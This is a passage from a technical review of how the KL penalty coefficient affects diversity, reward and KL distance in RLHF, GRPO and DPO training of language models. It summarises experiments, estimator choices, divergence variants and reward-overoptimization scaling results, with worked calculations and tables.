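The two experiments do not strictly contradict each other. Kirk's sweep has no value between 0.05 and 0.5, so diversity could have risen a little at 0.075 and fallen at higher values. The other experiment raised β by only 50%, compared with Kirk's hundredfold range, and its two values cannot show the shape of a curve.

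In their main runs on Reddit summaries, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with β = 0.05 and Llama-3.2-3B with β = 0.1, using the same learning rate and reward model. The smaller model gained 1.45 points of reward over its supervised version and lost 0.147 in embedding distance, while the larger one gained 1.01 points and lost 0.101. Both lost about 0.1 in embedding distance for each point of reward gained. This is what one would expect if a larger β simply meant less optimization, with a smaller gain in reward and a smaller loss of diversity, but it is not a clean test of β because the models also differ in size.

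### Equal rewards in path planning and ModeBench

Two studies that used right-or-wrong rewards rather than preference optimization also found that a stronger KL penalty preserves more diversity. Their tasks make it possible to count different correct answers exactly.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 nodes. The model receives a starting node and a target node and writes out a route, which earns a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. They measured diversity as the average number of different valid routes among 100 samples for the same pair of nodes.

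Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and stayed there, but its diversity kept falling until it produced only one route per pair. Accuracy on new pairs declined as training continued. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but did not reach full training accuracy. Larger coefficients increased diversity and lowered accuracy.

The decline continues after the model reaches perfect accuracy, even though every answer then earns the same reward. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, each training step still moves the policy further from an even spread. Suppose two next nodes are both valid and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. It samples one, receives a reward and makes that node slightly more probable, so the split becomes less even whichever node it sampled. These chance movements add up over many steps, and nothing in the reward reverses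 them.

This drift differs from the process described by the growth equation of Sinha and colleagues, in which common answers stop gaining probability once all rewards are equal. The drift also depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues analyse a basic method that reinforces every rewarded answer. GRPO first subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, so a group in which every answer is correct produces no reward-driven update. A model trained with GRPO should therefore drift much less after it reaches perfect accuracy.

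In a second experiment, where training included pairs of nodes the model had not seen before, a KL coefficient of 0.0001 gave the best balance. Stronger penalties hindered learning of the new pairs, while training with no penalty made the model forget routes it had learned earlier.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested larger models on ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct solutions each. The problems include colouring a graph, writing a Python function and choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses, so a change of wording does not count as a new solution. If q_c is the share of a model's correct answers that use solution c, the diversity measure is

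PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. An even split between two solutions gives 0.5, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.18. The formula excludes wrong answers, so a model cannot raise its PCMD just by being right more often.

d'Aliberti and colleagues varied β in RLVR on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaged over the three types of problem on which the starting model solved enough to give a reliable PCMD, a larger β preserved more diversity and lowered pass@8.

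That result agrees with the common expectation, but the formula for the optimum does not predict it. PCMD depends only on the relative odds of the correct answers, and when rewards are equal, β does not change those odds at the optimum. The difference between the runs must therefore come from how training proceeded. A stronger penalty plausibly counteracts chance imbalances before they grow, while a weak one would need far longer to undo them.

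### How the penalty enters the update

A given β can have quite different effects depending on how the software implements the penalty. Developers can either subtract their sampled estimate of the KL divergence from the reward or add it to the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators in both positions. For each token, with ρ = π_ref/π, they are

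K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that is correct on average can still give a wrong gradient.

When the KL estimate is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number that raises or lowers the reward for the whole sampled answer. When the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates it but ignores how a change in the policy affects which answers the policy samples. The correct gradient generally needs both the derivative of the estimate and the effect on sampling. Shah and colleagues show that, of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, because the derivative it omits averages to zero.

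The table shows this calculation for a single-token answer. Each entry is the penalty's effect on the token's log-probability when the policy samples it, and a positive value means the token becomes more probable. The last column lists what Shah and colleagues observed when training language models.

| | Policy 1%, reference 50% | Policy 50%, reference 1% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +3.9β | −3.9β | Stable |
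| K1 in the loss | −β | −β | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −45.1β | −2.9β | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | +49β | −0.98β | Stable |

K1 in the reward raises the probability of tokens that the policy underuses and lowers that of tokens it overuses, as a developer would want. K1 in the loss pushes every sampled token down by the same amount. These pushes cancel out on average, so β should have no systematic effect, but the added noise grows with β. In tests on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1, training with K1 in the loss was unstable at 0.1 and 1 for Qwen2.5-7B and at every tested value except 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

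Using K3 in the reward reduces variety the most. A token that the reference favours but the policy has almost dropped receives the heaviest penalty, so training lowers its probability further. A larger β therefore speeds up the collapse it is meant to prevent.

Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO popularized, strongly pushes up tokens that the policy gives less probability than the reference does, and slightly pushes down tokens that it gives more. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the push on each token is proportional to its probability under the reference minus its probability under the policy. This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence for the next token. K3 in the loss is therefore close to a forward KL penalty, which concentrates the optimal policy much less at small β than a reverse KL penalty does.

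The sweeps described so far differ in these respects. Kirk and colleagues and Sun and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, while Mukobi and colleagues put a forward KL penalty in the loss. Wang and colleagues also put their penalty in the loss, but they treat the log-ratio as a constant when they differentiate, so it acts like a reward penalty at each step. Because of these differences, the studies' values of β are not on a common scale, and their rewards also differ in scale.

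### Possible reasons for Kirk's result

A calculation suggests that something went wrong in the high-β runs. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so it would keep all of the reference's variety if it did not change. Suppose it instead writes one particular summary almost every time, and the reference writes that summary once in a million samples. The KL distance is then about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The resulting penalty is 0.14 points of reward at β = 0.01 and 13.8 points at β = 1.

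For comparison, PPO raised the average reward by 1.0 to 1.5 points in Sun and colleagues' summarization runs, although with different reward models. With gains of that size, a policy that collapsed at β = 1 would score far worse on its training objective than one that had not trained.

It is uncertain how close Kirk's model came to such a collapse. Its summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's at β = 0.05, and even less varied at β = 1. If the loss of diversity was severe, PPO most likely failed to optimize the objective, and the sweep is then weak evidence of how a well-optimized policy would behave. The published results do not identify the cause, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

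Kirk and colleagues describe one search over five learning rates for their LLaMA RLHF runs, choosing the rate with the highest reward on validation data, but no separate search for each KL coefficient β. A rate that works at β = 0.05 may be too high at β = 1.0, where the penalty changes the reward signal much more sharply. PPO can be fragile. In Mukobi and colleagues' hyperparameter searches, 37% of PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. Performance changed little when Kirk and colleagues varied the learning rate for their larger OPT models, but they appear to have done that only at β = 0.05, so the rate may still have been too high at larger values of β.

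Kirk and colleagues froze the first 80% of the model's layers to save computation. Freezing alone is a weak explanation, since it applied at every β and could not stop the policy from staying at its starting point. However, the policy also shared all its layers except the last with PPO's value function, which is trained to predict the reward an answer will earn. That reward includes the KL penalty, so a larger β can produce larger prediction errors and larger corrections to the trainable shared layers. Those corrections could damage the policy even while the penalty pulls it towards the reference.

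The runs also normalized the advantages, which measure how much better each answer did than predicted, by rescaling them to a standard spread. Near the optimum for a large β, the true advantages are close to zero, so much of the variation in the estimates is noise. Rescaling amplifies that noise, and the policy keeps taking sizeable steps even when little improvement is left.

The KL penalty favours both spreading probability across many summaries and writing text that the reference model finds probable. With exact optimization, these two pressures balance. But PPO made four passes over each batch of summaries, and the penalty's contribution stayed fixed during those passes while the policy changed. A summary could therefore keep gaining probability before the penalty reflected the increase. PPO limits how far this can go in one batch, but a large β makes the imbalance bigger. The policy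 would then drift towards safe, highly probable summaries, which is consistent with the loss of variety.

Using the K3 estimator in the reward would directly produce the pattern Kirk and colleagues found, because its push towards collapse grows with β. They describe the penalty as part of the reward but do not name an estimator. This is not evidence that they used K3, but a replication should check which estimator they used.

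The most useful missing measurement is the KL distance that each run reached. If the distance at β = 1 was large, PPO failed to hold the policy near the reference, which would favour explanations that involve unstable training. If it was small, the policy may have moved just far enough to drop the less probable summaries, which takes only 0.69 nats if those summaries hold half of the reference's probability. Repeating the sweep with several random seeds and a learning rate tuned for each β would also show whether the trend is real.

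### Raising β compared with rewarding diversity

Even where a larger β works as expected, other methods may preserve more variety at the same quality. Sun and colleagues mainly set out to test one such method, curiosity-driven RLHF. A small network learns to predict the model's next internal state from its current state and the token it chooses. The network's prediction error is added to the reward as a bonus, which shrinks as a situation becomes familiar. The bonus applies only when the model samples a token other than its most probable one, which happens about 20% of the time.

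The table gives their results for Reddit summaries. Each cell lists the values for the supervised model, plain RLHF and curiosity-driven RLHF, in that order. Embedding distance is one minus the similarity they report.

| | EAD | Embedding distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.84 / 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.30 / 0.33 | −0.52 / 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.83 / 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.62 / 2.02 / 2.02 |
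| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 / 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.32 | −0.31 / 1.14 / 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.44 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 2.32 / 3.33 / 3.49 |

On all four models, the curiosity bonus gave more variety than plain RLHF at the same β, with a reward at least as high. If plain RLHF behaves as it did in the comparison of 0.05 with 0.075, raising β would increase variety but lower the reward, and lowering β would do the reverse, so no setting would match the curiosity-trained model on both variety and reward. The argument is weaker for general instructions, where the curiosity bonus slightly lowered the reward on two of the four models, and a small increase in β might achieve something similar.

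The bonus mostly increased variety in wording. It recovered between 13% and 55% of the EAD that plain RLHF had lost, but only 6% to 18% of the embedding distance. When GPT-4 compared sets of summaries, it chose the curiosity-trained set as more varied in 46% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the new wording is wrong. One of the sample summaries that Sun and colleagues print contains "grearndschools", which counts as new under an n-gram measure.

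Summaries with equal reward may still differ in quality, because the scores come from the same reward model that training maximized. As a check, GPT-4 compared summaries from the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B and judged the curiosity-trained model's better in 27 of 50 cases. The reward model had first picked the best of ten summaries from each version, which tends to help the more varied one.

Rewarding diversity scores directly was less reliable. Sun and colleagues tested an earlier method that adds self-BLEU and embedding similarity to the reward. On Reddit summaries, it left three of the four models with less embedding diversity than plain RLHF.

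The RLVR study provides a more direct comparison because d'Aliberti and colleagues tested many values of β against a method designed to keep different solutions. Their method stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on all the stored solutions equally, however often the model finds each one. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding this replay to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, raised PCMD by 0.29 and pass@8 by 34 percentage points on average.

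They then compared the KL penalty with replay at equal diversity. Averaged over the three types of problem in the β sweep, the penalized model was less accurate than the replay model. But the KL penalty did better on the Python and snack problems, so replay's average advantage seems to come from the remaining type. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model. A KL penalty can only preserve solutions that the reference model already produces, and its solutions were varied enough on the Python and snack problems. Replay can also keep solutions that the model discovers during training, which matters more when the reference model produces few.

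## The KL coefficient in direct preference optimization

PPO and GRPO apply the KL penalty to answers the policy has just generated, so the penalty applies wherever the policy drifts from the reference model. DPO evaluates the policy only on stored pairs of answers, so β limits this drift much less directly, and the final KL distance depends heavily on the data and the length of training.

### Where β enters the loss

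Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

DPO assumes that a rater prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the familiar DPO loss, which is easier to read with a symbol for the margin, the difference between the two log-ratios:

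Δ = ln[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − ln[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

loss = −ln σ( βΔ )

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, because it enters only through the reference model. The loss has no term that measures KL on the policy's own samples.

The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude β / (1 + exp(βΔ)), and gradient descent increases Δ. Δ starts at zero, where the magnitude is β/2, so a larger β initially increases Δ faster. The gradient shrinks as Δ grows, and it shrinks sooner when β is large. The table shows the margin in nats for a single pair under plain gradient descent, assuming Δ grows at a rate equal to the gradient magnitude.

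| Training time | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 |

This may explain why descriptions of β conflict. *SP^2DPO* (2026) says that larger values give stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the model more tightly, the reverse of the usual account. In this example, that holds for a short run but not for a long one. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, which removes most of the early advantage of a large β, so the usual account is safer to rely on in practice.

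The margins in the table can grow without limit if the data contains only one verdict on each pair, because any increase in Δ lowers the loss and a flexible enough model can keep increasing Δ. β then affects only how fast the margin grows. The learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the pairs themselves determine how large it is when training stops. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and the data reflects that split, the loss instead has a minimum at Δ = ln(4)/β, or 13.9 nats at β = 0.1. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the loss with (βΔ − 1)², which gives the margin a fixed target of 10 nats at β = 0.1.

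### Probability outside the pairs

Fixing the margin between two answers does not determine how much probability the policy gives to other answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The data compares y₁ with y₂ twice, with one win each, and never includes y₃. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that does the same minimizes the loss. One such policy splits its probability evenly between y₁ and y₂, while another produces y₃ almost every time and so has almost no variety. If the reference gives each answer a probability of one third, the KL divergences of these policies from the reference are 0.41 and 1.10 nats, respectively. The DPO loss is the same for both policies, whatever the value of β.

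One reason to expect real runs to move probability away from the pairs is that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO. Those answers then resemble the reference model's own samples, so the average of ln[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which cannot be positive. The preferred answers therefore become less probable on average as the policy moves away from the reference, and the probability of the rejected answers usually falls further. The lost probability must go to answers outside the data.

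Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree with three branches at each node. They trained it on three demonstrations and then on a single preference, to exaggerate the shortage of data. DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss) all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the preference data, concentrating it on a few of them. The trend was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although reruns of the DPO test differed noticeably.

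### Win rate and KL distance

In their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC for one epoch at each of seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. They plot the KL distances but don't list them, so the trend is easier to read than the exact values.

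A smaller β generally led to a larger KL distance, but other factors also affected it. The distance rose almost steadily during the epoch. It was much larger for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger models under the same constraints, and generally smaller with IPO than with DPO at the same β.

The win rate first rose with KL distance and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues fitted it with a formula from earlier work on reward models, where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are fitted constants:

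win rate = d · ( a − b ln d )

This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well as this curve. The result therefore supports using the square root of KL as a scale more than it supports this particular curve.

Under weak KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 of 720 steps, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150. The timing is approximate because the study evaluated only a few checkpoints per run. How β affects the timing is also uncertain, since Rafailov and colleagues describe the decline in the smaller models as clearest under a low KL budget.

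This study measured quality, not diversity. A summary can lose to a human-written one because it is inaccurate or too long, but that doesn't show whether the model's sixteen summaries of a post resemble one another. An early peak in win rate is a reason to stop training early to preserve quality, but it doesn't show how much diversity the model had lost by then.

### Replacing reverse KL in the loss

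Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other measures of divergence from the reference policy. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the logarithm in the loss with another function. If u is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) )

For reverse KL, f′(u) is ln u + 1, which gives ordinary DPO. For forward KL it is −1/u. For Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both policies with their average, it is ln[ 2u/(1 + u) ]. A family called α-divergences, with f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α, runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. (This α is unrelated to the entropy coefficient in Soft Preference Learning.)

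At the same β, these functions require very different changes in the policy. If β is 0.1 and the preferred answer keeps its original probability, σ reaches 0.9 when the rejected answer becomes about 3.5 billion times less probable under reverse KL, but only 23 times less probable under forward KL.

The table shows this calculation alongside the results of Wang and colleagues, who trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and sampled 25 answers per prompt at temperature 1. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly.

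| | Required fall in rejected answer | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 3.5 billion times | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 7 billion times | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 860 times | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.026 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 144 times | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.028 | 0.206 |
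| α = 0.7 | 54 times | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 23 times | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.029 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied wording, with 39% more distinct two-word sequences than reverse KL, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. Jensen-Shannon barely differed from reverse KL on any measure. All six accuracies correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 256. If the test set had 256 pairs, Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL differed in accuracy by one pair.

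Wang and colleagues present the results as a trade-off that developers can adjust by choosing a divergence. The required falls suggest a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. At a given β, forward KL requires far less movement than reverse KL, so a model trained with it could keep more variety and learn less about preferences for the same reason that it would with a larger β. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary β for each divergence and compare the results at equal quality.

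Accuracy is also a poor proxy for quality. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between a DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs and its win rate. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Jensen-Shannon model did better on the MT-Bench chat benchmark than the reverse KL model, even though the reverse KL model had slightly higher accuracy. The forward KL model came last, slightly behind the α-divergence models.

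Sampling temperature affected the diversity of wording more than the choice of divergence did. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 lowered the reverse KL model's self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.798 and raised its distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657. But some of the added variety at high temperature may be nonsense.

Wang and colleagues tested how β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error grew during training, but less with a larger β. This fits the idea that β and training length jointly determine how far a model sharpens its preferences, but a model's confidence in ranking two given answers does not measure how varied its new answers are.

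### Later comparisons of divergences

Slocum and colleagues compared f-DPO with Soft Preference Learning in an appendix. They reused the setup of their chat experiment with seven values of α from 0 to 1, stopping at 1 because larger values produced incoherent text. They measured embedding distance and diversity ratings from a language model, so the test covers meaning as well as wording. The f-DPO results appear only as plotted points. All the runs used β = 0.1, so the comparison has the same weakness as the original study, since changing α also changes how strongly β restrains the policy.

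Other follow-up work measures only wording and token probabilities. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reuses the entropy measure from f-DPO and computes self-BLEU on five answers to each of 100 prompts. It also reports distinct-1 within a single answer, which detects repetition in that answer but not similarity between answers. A model that gave the same reply every time could therefore score highly if that reply repeated few words.

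*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the divergence between high-reward and low-reward answers, while the objective is still based on ordinary KL to the reference policy. The paper proves that, with suitable choices of function, the average reward keeps rising until the policy gives only the highest-reward answers. This guarantee concerns reward and does not protect good answers that score slightly lower.

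### Sweeps of β and the evidence on diversity

There is little evidence on how β alone affects diversity in DPO. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct test in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models at six values of β. They used the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens as a proxy for per-input diversity and measured across-input diversity with EAD.

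They found that a slightly lower likelihood of the preferred answers tended to go with more diverse output and better performance on new prompts. Very large margins between preferred and rejected answers sometimes went with lower win rates, especially after 1,000 steps (about half an epoch on one of their two datasets). Likelihood and margin both depend on β, the learning rate and training time, so these relationships do not isolate the effect of β.

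The study also shows that diversity does not always fall throughout a DPO run. As the preferred answers lose probability, the distribution over next tokens can flatten, and Shi and colleagues warn that too much flattening leads to faults such as switching between languages. Entropy that rose and then fell was a particularly strong sign of trouble. Higher token entropy can therefore mean more useful variety or more errors, and one has to read or score whole answers to know which.

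A more recent sweep, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), covers a wide range of β but measures quality and KL distance instead of diversity. It uses online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge turns them into pairs. At β = 0.1, the quality rating peaked at 357 Elo points, where the smoothed KL value was 0.061. At β = 0.002, the rating peaked at 1,122, where the KL value was 0.887. Dividing β by 50 multiplied the KL value by about 15. Smaller values of β generally gave better ratings, though not at every step of the sweep.

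Slocum and colleagues found the opposite with stored pairs. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in an established DPO recipe substantially improved problem-solving. Online training may tolerate a small β better because the model samples the answers that gain probability, and the judge can then mark down the bad ones. The two studies also differ in their models and tasks, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. If it is right, the β values that give the best quality online may also allow a large loss of variety, but the sweep did not test that.

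The choice of pairs can matter a great deal even at a fixed β. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before DPO training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. For ordinary DPO, they labelled correctly formatted answers as preferred and badly formatted ones as rejected, so the labels favoured no name over another. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's relative odds among valid answers at any β. DPO still reduced variety, and online training reduced it more than training on stored pairs.

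DivPO keeps the DPO loss but selects different pairs. Among valid answers, it prefers rare ones to common ones, and it adds some pairs of valid and invalid answers to maintain the format. With β at 0.1, online DivPO produced up to 45.6% more diversity across the three attributes than online DPO, and its answers also scored higher for quality.

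## KL distance from the reference as a measure of dose

Neither β nor the number of steps shows how far a policy has moved from the reference, so researchers comparing runs often plot their results against KL distance. The distance is the dose, and reward or diversity is the response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during a run to keep the distance near a target.

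KL distance is also directly linked to the training objective. Pan and colleagues show that the policy with the smallest KL distance for a given average reward has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy. At the optimum, the KL distance is therefore the smallest that any policy with the same average reward could have.

### Why the square root

Many plots use the square root of KL distance, and a short calculation explains why. Take the formula for the optimal policy and write s for 1/β:

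π_s(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z(s)

The number s is the strength of the tilt towards high rewards, and s = 0 gives back the reference policy. Putting this formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL( π_s ‖ π_ref ) = s · E_s[r] − ln Z(s)

where E_s[r] is the tilted policy's average reward. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the reward under the reference policy. When s is small,

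E_s[r] ≈ μ + sσ²

ln Z(s) ≈ sμ + s²σ²/2

KL ≈ s(μ + sσ²) − sμ − s²σ²/2 = s²σ²/2

The average reward has risen by sσ², which equals σ · √(2 · KL). Doubling the tilt therefore doubles the reward gain but quadruples the KL distance, so a plot of reward against the square root of KL starts as a straight line.

The approximation fails quickly once the tilt is large. In the earlier example, where 80% of raters prefer answer A and the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the variance of the reward is 0.48. At β = 2, the formula gives 0.060 nats and the exact distance is 0.057. At β = 1, the formula gives 0.24 and the exact distance is 0.19. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 24 nats, but the exact distance cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, because the reference gives A half the time.

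The variance in the formula also means that one value of β gives different doses on different prompts. If the reward model scores all likely answers to a prompt about equally, the policy moves little on that prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is also slow on such prompts, because the gradient nearly vanishes when the reward varies little among the policy's answers. An average distance of 5 nats can therefore combine prompts on which the policy moved 10 nats with others on which it hardly moved, and diversity may have fallen just as unevenly.

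### Reward curves from 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters with PPO and found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. Their β was only 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. They explained the linear relationship much as above and inferred that most of RLHF training involves only small changes to the policy. The relationship is weak evidence for that, because if rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution, the gain from an optimal tilt equals σ · √(2 · KL) at every distance.

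Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of that shape for bounded rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the average reward can rise by at most R_max · √(KL/2).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, followed the curve past the point where training starts to do harm. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human raters. Its scores were the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and optimized GPT-3 policies against those proxies. With d for the square root of KL distance, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

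best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d · ( a − b · d )

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · ( a − b · ln d )

The constants a and b take different values in the two formulas, and b was smaller for larger proxy reward models. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very short runs. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted this formula to DPO win rates.

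KL distance was a better common scale than step count in experiments by Gao and colleagues. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold reward at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy had moved less from the reference after the same number of steps. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. But they warn that the penalty result may depend on their hyperparameters, and they did not measure diversity.

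### How distance grows with steps

When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. The small-tilt formula gives this result if every step adds about the same amount to s, because s is then proportional to the number of steps and KL is proportional to s². If the steps went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to their number. Quadratic growth therefore suggests that successive updates push the policy in the same direction. This is only an analogy, because PPO does not tilt the policy exactly as the formula does, and PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth.

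With a strong enough penalty, the distance levelled off, but it can also fall. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares ordinary RLHF with ABC, a method that spreads the reward over an answer's tokens. In its plot of reward against KL, the ordinary RLHF policy moved too far from the reference and then came part of the way back. A single KL value can therefore correspond to two points in the same run, with different rewards and perhaps different diversity. ABC earned a higher reward at almost every distance, so the reward at a given KL distance also depends on the algorithm.

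### The distance of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does change the distribution of answers that a user sees, so it has a KL distance too. Suppose no two answers receive the same reward, and let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below the selected one. The best of n answers has a u close to 1, with probability density n · u^(n−1). A single ordinary answer would have density 1, so the distance is the average of the log of that ratio:

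KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because ln u averages −1/n. The distance is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64, and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The formula gives an upper limit on the distance when many samples are identical, as they are for a model that has already lost most of its variety. If the best answer has probability 0.5, the distance cannot exceed 0.69 nats at any n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs cases in which the true distance levels off well below the formula, then climbs again when n is large enough for the samples to include a rarer, better answer.

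In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold reward and to go past it. They therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL but are unrelated to reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

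Best-of-n seems to use little more KL than necessary. In simulations with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that the best-of-n policy stayed within 0.01 nats of the ideal policy at the same KL distance from the reference, for every n up to 1,000. If language models behave similarly, most of the extra KL that PPO uses compared with best-of-n comes from imperfect optimization, and the changes it reflects may also affect diversity.

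### Equal distances with unequal diversity

Even within one method, KL distance does not determine how varied the answers are. The table shows three changes to a policy with 16 possible answers. In the last two rows, the reference spreads 90% of its probability evenly over eight answers (group A) and 10% evenly over the other eight (group B). The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy.

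| Change | KL distance | Entropy, before and after | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 equally likely answers reduced to 4 | 1.39 nats | 2.77, 1.39 | 16, 4 |
| A falls to 10% and B rises to 90% | 1.76 nats | 2.40, 2.40 | 11.1, 11.1 |
| B disappears and A rises to 100% | 0.11 nats | 2.40, 2.08 | 11.1, 8 |

Swapping the two groups moves the policy farther than collapsing from 16 answers to 4 does, but it does not reduce entropy. Dropping group B moves the policy very little but removes half of the possible answers.

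KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy, which explains the difference. When 16 equally likely answers shrink to 4, the cross-entropy stays at 2.77, so the KL distance comes entirely from lost entropy. In the swap, entropy stays at 2.40 while the cross-entropy rises to 4.16, because the policy now mostly gives answers that are unlikely under the reference.

Which of these changes training favours depends on the reward. Equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds at the optimum, so narrowing from 16 answers to 4 would be optimal only if the four scored higher than the rest. If all 16 scored the same, the 1.39 nats would come entirely from faulty or unfinished optimization.

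For a small tilt, the change in entropy has a simple form as well:

change in entropy ≈ −s · Cov( r, ln π_ref )

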